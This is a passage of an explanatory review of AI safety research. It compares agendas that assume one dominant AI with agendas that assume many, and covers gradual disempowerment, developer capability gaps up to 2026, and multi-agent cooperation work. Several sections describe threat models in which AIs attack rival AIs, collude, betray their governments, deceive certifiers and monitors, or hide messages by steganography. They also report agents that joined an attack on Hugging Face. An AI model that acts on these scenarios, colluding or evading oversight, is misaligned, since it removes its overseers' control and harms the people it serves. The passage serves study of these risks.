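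Neither Christiano's case nor Critch's relied on a single AI taking over the world. Critch put the chance of such a takeover this century at about 3% at most. He gave a chance of 10% or more that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Christiano still defended one-to-one alignment, while Critch ranked cooperation above it as a subject for new researchers. They disagreed mainly over whether aligned AIs and their users would reach agreements in time. People who expect many AIs can therefore favor either kind of research, which counts against the idea that this forecast alone determines what people study.

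### A million AIs that are almost aligned

Critch supported his point about degrees with arithmetic. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He concluded that it is unsafe to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect.

If 0.9999 is the probability that one AI causes no disaster, the calculation assumes that a million AIs fail independently and that any single failure is fatal. If the AIs instead share one design and all work or all fail together, the chance that everything goes well is 99.99%. If they fail independently but society can survive up to 200 failures at once, people are almost certainly safe, because the expected number of failures is 100 and more than 130 would be rare. Critch's conclusion follows only if one faulty AI can destroy the world despite all the others. People usually associate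 that danger with a dominant AI, but his story does not contain one.

The number can also describe how much of the original purpose survives each time one AI hands work to the next, which fits the story better. After 10,000 handovers, about 37% of the purpose remains, and after a million, practically none. This reading doesn't require any single failure to be fatal or the losses to be independent. But if people restore the original purpose after every 100 handovers, the losses don't accumulate beyond 1%. The damage then comes from the boards' decision to abolish the checks, so the dispute is again about whether competition would force them to do it. Critch also raised the possibility that a well enough aligned AI would correct itself, though he doubted that designers could rely on this.

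### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that companies have alien goals. Krueger was again a co-author, and they cited both his earlier work with Critch and the production web. They began by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content.

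If AIs do this work, people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compared the result to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and so has less need to listen to them. Alignment can make the problem worse, because an AI that does whatever its government wants will not refuse to fire on a crowd, as a human police officer might. Kulveit and colleagues listed this kind of obedience among the reasons states would have to replace their officials.

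This is a different reply to Christiano's question, because it doesn't require any AI to make a mistake on behalf of its principal. The people who lose are those who have no powerful AI working for them. Employers and governments used to protect these people to some extent, because they needed their labour. Critch and Russell give a smaller example, in which employers use an algorithm to predict which job applicants the police will arrest. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the arrests appear to confirm its predictions. The algorithm does what employers and the police asked, but it doesn't work for the applicants.

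Kulveit and colleagues warned that one remedy, taxing the profits from AI to pay everybody an income, would make people more dependent on the state just when it no longer needed them. They argued more generally that influence over one system can be used to weaken people's hold on others. Automated companies, for example, could use their wealth to lobby governments and shape public opinion, and the resulting laws could make them richer still.

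In the milder outcome they described, people live well but have less and less say. In the worse one, AIs can use land and energy so productively that people can no longer afford either. Owning capital might protect some people, as Christiano's calculation suggests. But Kulveit and colleagues pointed to the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The two cases may differ in the return on investment. Somebody who earns 5% a year on their wealth in an economy that grows by 10% has only about a tenth of their original share after 50 years, even if they spend nothing.

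The comparison with oil states is the main historical support for the argument, but it also provides evidence against it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens at all.

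Kulveit and colleagues also used "alignment" more broadly than Christiano, for how well any system, including a whole society, gives people what they want. When they wrote that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, they had a far more demanding goal in mind than the one in Christiano's definition. One of their proposals, giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests, still depends on aligning individual AIs, because a delegate that betrayed its owner would be useless. For the larger problem they called for research on "ecosystem alignment", and they admitted that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

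*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopted the idea and classed gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. Much of the remedy it proposed lay outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure that people's needs are met. A critical reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examined the scenario alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It objected that such accounts combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. This combination is a weak point because a wave of unemployment could reduce demand for what AIs produce or lead voters to halt their development. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues would need people to lose political influence early enough to prevent such a halt.

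### When one-to-one alignment would be enough

In the lake example, one-to-one alignment could produce a good result if Ana and Ben signed a binding agreement not to exploit the lake. A fine of more than 1 for exploiting it would make restraint the better choice for both AIs, but the fine would have to be more than 10 if inspectors noticed only one offence in ten. If rival companies' AIs negotiated a limit on pollution and kept to it even when breaking it would have been profitable and hard to detect, that would be good evidence that one-to-one alignment can be enough.

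Repeated interaction can replace a formal agreement. Suppose each AI restrains its catch until the other exploits the lake, then exploits it in every later season. An AI that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each season that follows, so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another season is always at least 50%. But if one season of heavy fishing could destroy the lake, there may be no later season in which to punish cheating. Kosoy's proposal has a similar limitation, since the aligned AIs have to finish designing cooperative ones before the damage becomes permanent.

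Ana and Ben might also care about each other. If each values the other's payoff more than half as much as their own, both AIs will limit their catch without any agreement or threat. But aligned AIs act on their users' indifference as well as their goodwill, so Ana and Ben could cooperate perfectly with each other and still take all the fish that a village on the far shore depends on.

The hardest test of one-to-one alignment is what happens to people in the villagers' position, who have no capital and no powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the share of national income that AIs produce and the share of major company decisions that they make. If both shares rose steeply in a country while these people kept their incomes and could still change the law, one-to-one alignment and the country's existing institutions would have been enough there. If these people lost their influence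 instead, researchers would first have to check whether the AIs had been serving their users, since the cause might be the ordinary misalignment that Kosoy saw in the production web.

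## 2021–2026: whether one AI developer is pulling ahead

By 2026, enough companies had built powerful AIs for researchers to measure the gaps between them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

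These changes make the race look closer than it was, because Epoch AI counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to another OpenAI model, o1, which led for 98 more days. OpenAI was therefore ahead for over six months. Epoch AI also counts a new leader whenever a model scores higher, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

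The size of the gap between companies matters more than how often the lead changes. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The top score had risen by 16 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, and at that rate a two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

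Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Fable 5.1 and was just behind GPT-6 Astra and a newer Anthropic model. In a separate November ranking, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by models from OpenAI and Google.

Other developers were months behind. Some of them publish *open-weight* models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by four months on average. They counted an open model as having caught up unless the older leading model was clearly better. If it must score higher than the older model, the gap grows to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models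 tend to do worse on tests that are not public, and the leading companies do not always release their best systems.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the output of American models, which they could use for training. The leading American companies may have been pulling ahead as a group, but no single company was pulling ahead of all the others.

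### What a gap of a few months is worth

The formula for a lead, in which the advantage doubles with every doubling time that fits into the gap, gives these ratios of capability:

| Gap | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 128 |
| Four months | 2 | 16 | about 170,000 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 128 | about 1.5 billion |

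The first column is closest to recent measurements. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every four months. That rate may overstate progress on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that tests favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. He pointed out that the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that led its index, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

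A rival whose AI is half as capable as the leader's can still earn money, defend itself and catch up. Today's gaps between developers would become decisive only if capability doubled in weeks rather than months, or if the gaps grew much longer.

The gaps could grow if followers stopped learning from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider, because the companies can train on the output of American models and use methods already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind with this help and would be 13 or 14 months behind without it. If capability doubles every four months, losing the help would raise the American advantage from about 3 times to about 10 times.

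A company that kept its best AI secret would give its rivals less of this help. That AI would also be missing from the public rankings, so a runaway lead might not show up in them at first.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubling time could fall if AIs took over the research that produces better AIs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In the same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. GPT-6.2 Astra later became OpenAI's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his commentary on the company's safety report.

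AI can lead a substantial share of research without speeding it up much. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as the last human tasks disappeared, and it would be hard to foresee from the modest gains before then.

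For AI progress to sustain itself, research also has to speed up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes twice as much work as the last, the first takes 4 months, and no people or chips are added. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next two take 5.3 and 7.1 months. If each makes research 2.5 times as fast, the next two take 3.2 and 2.6 months.

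Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. If they are right, companies still need more money, people and chips to keep up their pace, though that could change as AIs take over more of the research.

Having more chips than its rivals does little by itself to make a company dominant. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power used. If each step took ten times as much as the last, a company with twice its rival's chips would be only about 0.3 of a step ahead.

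A company would also have to keep the benefits of self-improvement to itself, and so give up the income from selling access to its best AI. A company with enough money from investors could afford this for a while, but the money might run out before secrecy proved worthwhile.

### Conditions for one superintelligence or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from 2023, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked when a lead would leave only one superintelligence in power. They assumed that the first AI to become powerful enough would try to disable the second before the second could protect itself. Let *A* be the time the first AI needs to prepare and carry out its attack, *D* the time the second needs to build a defence, and *L* the time by which the second lags behind. The attack succeeds if

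*A* < *L* + *D*

For example, if the second AI is seven weeks behind and needs one week to build a defence, the first AI's attack has to take less than eight weeks to succeed. Several AIs can survive only if the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than building the defence.

The condition does not include the length of the takeoff, because the takeoff delays both AIs equally. Bostrom had argued that an accelerating takeoff would widen the gap between projects. A wider gap makes no difference in this model, because timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds. Rapid progress can still matter indirectly if a more capable AI needs less time to attack, since the leader could then win without a longer lag.

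Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculated probabilities from estimates. If the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, with only a few days' uncertainty about each, a single superintelligence is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the probability of a single superintelligence is about 0.3%.

They thought attacks might well be faster than defences, at least when neither side invests much. If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker gets in. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides invest more.

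An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. But if a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggested making a failed attack worse for the aggressor, for instance through trade that it would lose.

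An AI that does not know whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself. An AI with many rivals does too, since it has to defeat them all to rule alone. If it has an 80% chance of defeating each of nine rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all nine is only 13%. The close race between several companies in 2026 therefore makes a single winner less likely in this model, unless one attack would work against all of them.

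Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, so does a single winner, but about a tenth of a large population will be aligned, and those AIs can speak up for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged that people might die in wars between the other AIs. Carlsmith's point about common causes is another difficulty, because if the 10% is the chance that the whole field has solved alignment, either all the AIs are aligned or none are, and having more of them does not help.

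The model also assumes that AIs do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defended this with two reasons that the political scientist James Fearon gave for why rational opponents may fight even when a deal would leave both better off. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, and the two may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. An AI that is behind gains little from concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway.

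### Superintelligences that make a deal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's research agenda, expected superintelligences to be better at making deals. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that several superintelligences would reach agreements with one another and leave humans out.

Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's resources, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each AI has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so it expects 40% from fighting. Both prefer a peaceful split, which gives each of them 50%. If humans can't threaten the AIs or sell them anything they need, giving humans a share would only leave less for the AIs.

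Fearon's problem of trust may be smaller for software than for governments. Superintelligences might be able to check each other's code, as the FairBot programs do, or they could build a new AI that they both understood.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future, has such a deal in both its endings. In one, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, but each government believes its AI is negotiating peace on its behalf. The AIs propose to design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to replace them and enforce the treaty. Instead, it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own aims, and humanity dies out. The deal resembles the merger of American and Russian machines that Good imagined in 1962.

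In the other ending, the American AI serves the people who oversee it, but the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space. The Americans do well because an AI that serves them takes part in the bargaining, which is an argument for one-to-one alignment even in a world with several superintelligences. The argument is less comforting for people whose AI betrays them or who have no AI.

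Both endings start with several powerful AIs and move towards a single one that the others agreed to build. A dominant AI could therefore appear even if no company ever got far ahead.

People might be able to prevent such a deal while they still controlled the chips and electricity, because they could reward any AI that told them about it. If ten AIs were plotting together and each had an independent 5% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. But if the AIs had similar training and aims, perhaps none would. Drexler proposed giving AIs different training and information to make them more independent.

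Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also gives researchers a reason to study the alignment of one AI without expecting only one to exist. If every superintelligence ignores what people want, the number of them makes little difference to people. The argument does not explain why an AI should have one principal, since an AI could bargain for a single person, a government or everybody.

### How to count copies

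A developer can run many copies of the same model, so it is not obvious how many AIs there are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Epoch AI's estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. This was the upper end of its range and assumed the agents ran on cheap models. They would all be copies of a much smaller number of trained models.

Suppose one company runs a million copies of a model, and Ana and Ben use one each. When checking for dangerous flaws, it makes sense to count the copies as one AI, because they all have the same flaws. But if Ana and Ben both want the last concert ticket, their copies count as two AIs, because even identical copies can work against each other when they bid for different people.

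The number of AIs that matters for a takeover is the number of groups of copies that share an aim and can coordinate. METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face described about 1,200 agents from one company, about 700 of which joined the attack. These agents fell somewhere between one AI and 1,200 independent ones, because they coordinated but were also divided.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model depends on how many opponents an attacker has to defeat separately. A million copies of an AI would count as a single opponent if an attacker could shut them all down by breaking into one company's data centres. Copies of an open-weight model on thousands of privately owned computers would be much harder to eliminate, even though they all started out the same.

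As Grace noted in 2014, the most capable AI in the world need not be a single actor. If one model won nearly the whole market but each copy tried to do what its own user wanted, there would be billions of single/single cases, and users would still have conflicts with one another. But if the copies put the company's wishes or some shared aim of their own ahead of what their users wanted, they would act much more like the single dominant AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

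## Research that assumed many agents, and what it suggests about a different agenda

Computer scientists were studying groups of machines with different owners in the early 1990s, before alignment was a field, and other researchers have since assumed many AIs in their work. The problems they chose are the best available guide to what alignment researchers might have studied if they had expected many AIs early on.

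### Machines that negotiate for their owners

In 1994, the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin published *Rules of Encounter*, a book on how programs with different owners should reach agreements. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gave the example of palmtop computers that arrange their owners' schedules and would come into conflict because their owners want different things. They described this multi/multi problem about 25 years before Critch and Krueger introduced the term.

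If one company designs all the machines, it can build in whatever behaviour is best for the group. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied the case where each machine has its own designer, so nobody can do that. People can still choose the rules of negotiation, and the two researchers looked for rules that give designers no reason to build machines that lie.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a delivery robot at a post office on a ring road 8 kilometres long. Ana's robot has letters for kilometre 1 and kilometre 5, and Ben's has one for kilometre 4. Working separately, each robot would have to drive 8 kilometres, but one robot can deliver everything in a single loop. If the robots toss a fair coin to decide which one drives it, each drives 4 kilometres on average.

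Ana's robot can do better by hiding the letter for kilometre 1. It can then claim that it would need to drive only 6 kilometres on its own, which gives it an excuse to refuse the whole loop. Ben's robot has to drive 8 kilometres anyway and loses nothing by taking Ana's other letter along. Ana's robot secretly drives to kilometre 1 and back, so it drives 2 kilometres instead of 4.

The remedy is to give all the declared letters to one robot and to weight the coin. The weights maximize the product of the distances that the two robots save. If Ana's robot lies and then has to drive the loop with probability *p*, it appears to save 6 − 8*p*, and Ben's saves 8*p*. The product

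8*p* × (6 − 8*p*)

is largest when *p* is 3/8. Ana's robot then drives 8 kilometres with probability 3/8 and 2 kilometres otherwise, which averages 4.25. Honesty would have given it a fair coin and an average of 4, so the lie no longer pays.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that lying never helps under this rule if the tasks are *concave*, meaning that an extra errand never adds more work to a long list than to a shorter part of that list. Searches of a shared database meet this condition, but deliveries on a complicated road network may not. In those deliveries, a robot can sometimes gain by adding a decoy, such as a pointless letter that it writes itself.

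According to *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, a set of seminar notes on the 1994 book, the theory assumes that the machines ignore future negotiations, have the same cost for any given task and cannot pay one another. A more important assumption is that each machine's goals already match its designer's. That was reasonable when programmers wrote a machine's goals by hand, but it leaves out single/single alignment entirely.

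### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building that researchers at Stanford planned to fill with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought it unrealistic for one programmer to control all the robots, especially as robots would come and go. But if the robots had to negotiate at every step, they would get little else done. The paper's solution was a *social law*, a rule such as "keep to the right" that every programmer obeys and can expect the others to obey.

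They worked out such laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Robots that cannot sense one another can avoid collisions if they all follow one path that winds through every square and returns to its start. But this is slow. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the square just behind it.

A better law is possible if robots can see the squares next to them. It turns some rows and columns into one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and makes robots follow a fixed procedure in the blocks between the streets. Each robot can still choose its own route. If the number of robots is proportional to the square root of *n*, a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps under this law, ignoring terms that matter little on a large grid. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long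 as on an empty grid.

A strict law makes other robots predictable but leaves each robot fewer options. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem of finding a law with the right balance is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also identified restrictions that make the problem manageable.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that social laws may not be stable, since a robot might do better by breaking a law that the others obey. A law to keep right is stable because a robot that drives on the left is likely to crash, but a limit on fishing is not, as the example of Ana's and Ben's boats showed. Shoham and Tennenholtz's approach is therefore better suited to a university department whose members trust each other than to rival companies.

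### Conflict and cooperation as safety problems

A few of the 2015 grants went to work in this tradition, but researchers worried about very powerful AI began writing their own multi-agent research agendas around 2020. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020), who worked at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked how to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform the world. He looked for technical measures and policies, drawing on the study of international relations as well as machine learning and decision theory.

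A coming shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. In the earlier example, two AIs each expect 40% of the world's resources from a war and 50% from a peaceful split. If one of them will be strong enough by next year to win 90% of the time, it will then expect 72% from a war and accept no less, which leaves its rival at most 28%. The rival does better to attack now and expect 40%, although both would get 50% from an even split that lasted.

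Neither AI has made a mistake or lacks information. The growing AI would promise to accept half next year, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise. As with the two fishing boats, aligning each AI better with its owner would not help. The AIs need a way to make commitments that will still bind them after the balance of power changes.

Allan Dafoe and colleagues defined a broader subject later that year. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary of their paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. The examples range from scheduling meetings to keeping the peace. Dafoe and colleagues gave a hopeful reason for studying such problems: human civilization depends on cooperation, and AI could provide new tools for it. They didn't need to forecast how many powerful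 AIs there would be, because billions of people already have to cooperate.

The organizers of a related workshop began circulating their plans on 4 June 2020, around the time Critch and Krueger published their argument. The two efforts were connected, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) thanks Critch for his comments. It also thanks Bostrom, so the best-known analyst of a single dominant AI helped with an agenda for many agents.

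The paper inspired the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of about $15 million. That was more than the $11 million programme the Future of Life Institute launched in 2015, although donors had become much more interested in AI safety by then. Because the paper came first, the foundation's money cannot explain why Dafoe and colleagues chose the subject.

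### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In 2020, Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 for how much further contributions would help to prevent human extinction or something equally bad. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave a 2 to *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents through rewards while they interact, although it might seem an obvious recommendation for somebody who expects many AIs. He also estimated how neglected each area was, with 10 as the most neglected.

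| Research area | Humans/AIs | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning people's preferences | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
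| Interaction between people and robots | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Collective decisions by algorithm | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

"Zero" stands for research in which no human takes part. Critch thought companies would mainly use multi-agent reinforcement learning to deploy fleets of fast machines that might endanger society. Even research on cooperation between machines could backfire, since machines that cooperate very well might gradually exclude people. He still rated the area's educational value 6 out of 10, because it shows researchers how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

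The scores rise with the number of humans. Areas with no human average 2, those with one average 4.75 and those with several average 7. The number of AIs makes little difference. The eight areas with one AI average 4.5 and the two with several average 5. The scores are one person's judgement of ten areas, but they suggest that Critch's expectation of many AIs mainly made him want research on how multiple people could control them.

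His low score for preference learning is harder to accept. He argued that advertisers would pay for this research anyway, and that faster progress on alignment would bring powerful AI into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties. He acknowledged that this opinion was unpopular. His argument assumes that the commercial version, which predicts what customers will buy or click on, will also be good enough for an AI that runs a company or a power grid.

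Critch wanted computer scientists to prepare for laws that governments had not yet written. A company can reject a demand for accountable algorithms as impossible if nobody knows how to make them, but that excuse is weaker once researchers have published a method. He also rated interpretability highly, partly because organizations that rely heavily on AI will find it hard to cooperate if they can't understand each other's systems.

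### Three ways a group of agents can fail

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues sorted failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

- In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash may swerve into each other.
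- In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when Ana's and Ben's assistants bid far too much for one concert ticket.
- In *collusion*, agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Tomašev and colleagues mention pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without ever exchanging a message.

A remedy for one of these failures can cause another. Two shops' pricing agents may need a private channel to avoid ordering from the same supplier at once, but they can then use it to fix prices.

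Hammond and colleagues listed seven conditions that make failures more likely: private information, the structure of the network connecting the agents, selection for harmful traits, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, a lack of trust, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new openings for attackers. They observed that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and recommended testing them together. They also proposed training agents to reward each other for cooperation, and using the fact that an AI's code is easier to open to inspection than a human mind.

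They left the one-AI case because companies were about to deploy large numbers of agents. But Parkes, Wellman and Conitzer, who also helped write the report, had received grants in 2015 for work on several agents or principals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had already discussed Wellman's use of markets to distribute tasks among machines. So some of the people who study many AIs today were doing so long before the current products existed.

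*Institutional AI* (2026) adds false consensus, where agents agree too early and their agreement hides an error. Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If four of them copy the first, all five agree, but the answer is right only 80% of the time. A person who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability will trust the less accurate procedure more, even though none of the agents is deceptive.

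### AGI as a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues went further and questioned whether AGI will arrive as one system. According to their *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Their main argument is economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper, specialized agents, which pass work they can't do to other agents. A better method of distributing tasks could suddenly make such a network much more capable. The change might go unnoticed because no single system in the network would pass a test for AGI.

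They also argued from the weaknesses of individual models, but that argument is now weaker. In December 2025 they wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by May 2026, counting tasks the model completes half the time. The more a single model can do, the less a group is needed to reach general ability, though cheap specialists may still be worth buying.

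To make a network of agents safe, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a controlled marketplace with four layers of protection.

- Market rules would link each agent to a legal owner, make agents deposit money that they lose if they behave maliciously, and pause trading when activity becomes erratic.
- Entry standards would require each agent to be aligned, interpretable, resistant to attack and easy to stop.
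- Monitors would look for stable clusters of agents that together solve problems none could solve alone.
- Regulators would assign liability and limit how much computing power anyone can accumulate.

If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues recognized that the layers work well together only if their failures are largely unrelated. An agent that can deceive the people who certify it might well deceive the monitors too.

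The market rules borrow from economics. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so the operator would charge it a high fee. Safety checks add costs that put careful agents at a disadvantage, a problem that had worried Christiano. Tomašev and colleagues suggested safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more.

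Tomašev and colleagues thought that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people could regulate visible transactions instead of a hidden thought process. This advantage depends on the transactions being what they seem. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one, among the forms of collusion. Tomašev and colleagues also warned that agents could overwhelm human inspectors with sheer volume.

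*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis but argues that the same rules would be necessary if AGI arrived as one system, because that system would still have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. Christiano had likewise thought that single/single alignment mattered however many AIs there were. Advocates of each agenda therefore have reasons for it that do not depend on whether they expect one dominant AI or many.

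### What the two agendas share

Comparing the questions shows which parts of the research an expectation of many AIs would have changed.

| Research question | When researchers start from one AI | When they start from many |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Does this AI have a motive that its makers did not intend? | Can AIs and their owners also check each other's promises? |
| Robustness | Does the AI behave well in unfamiliar situations? | Does it also withstand hostile messages from other agents? |
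| Learning what people want | What does this person want? | The same question, for every agent in the group |
| Shutdown | Will the AI let people switch it off? | Can people also stop the work that it has passed on? |
| Commitment | Hardly arises | How can an AI make a promise that others can rely on? |
| Bargaining | Hardly arises | Which rules lead to a deal instead of a fight? |
| Collusion | Arises when AIs supervise other AIs | How can people detect agents that secretly cooperate? |
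| Aggregation | Arises when the AI serves several people | How should conflicting wishes count in a joint decision? |
| Stable goals | Will an AI keep its goals when it rewrites itself? | Receives little emphasis |
| Irreversible mistakes | How can the makers of the first superintelligence get it right at once? | Less pressing if other AIs can contain a faulty one |
| Stopping rivals | What is the safest order that would prevent others from building dangerous AI? | Gives way to rules for living with rivals |

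The first four questions belong to both agendas. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that the agents in their marketplace "must all be individually aligned", and listed the same training methods they had described as products of the one-AI assumption. They expected those methods to need changes because an agent in a market deals mostly with other agents, some hostile, rather than with a trusted user.

Collusion is also becoming a concern in the one-AI agenda. Hammond and colleagues pointed out that many proposals for making a single AI safe rely on several AIs, for instance by having one check another's work. Such a proposal fails if the AIs cooperate against the person they should be helping.

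The problem of aggregating preferences depends on the number of people, so it is not specific to research that assumed one AI or to research that assumed many. Yudkowsky centred his 2004 proposal on it while expecting one AI to determine the future. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed many machines, each with a single designer who had clear goals. Expecting many AIs can therefore encourage researchers to assume one principal per AI, since conflicts between people then appear as conflicts between their machines.

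### Whether the same research would have happened anyway

Hammond and colleagues gave two reasons why researchers had neglected groups of AIs. Such groups were rare, and even a single advanced AI presented many unsolved problems, with groups being strictly more complicated. Neither reason involves a dominant AI. This supports the view that researchers would have begun with one AI whatever they had expected, though Hammond and colleagues were writing in hindsight and wanted to justify a new field.

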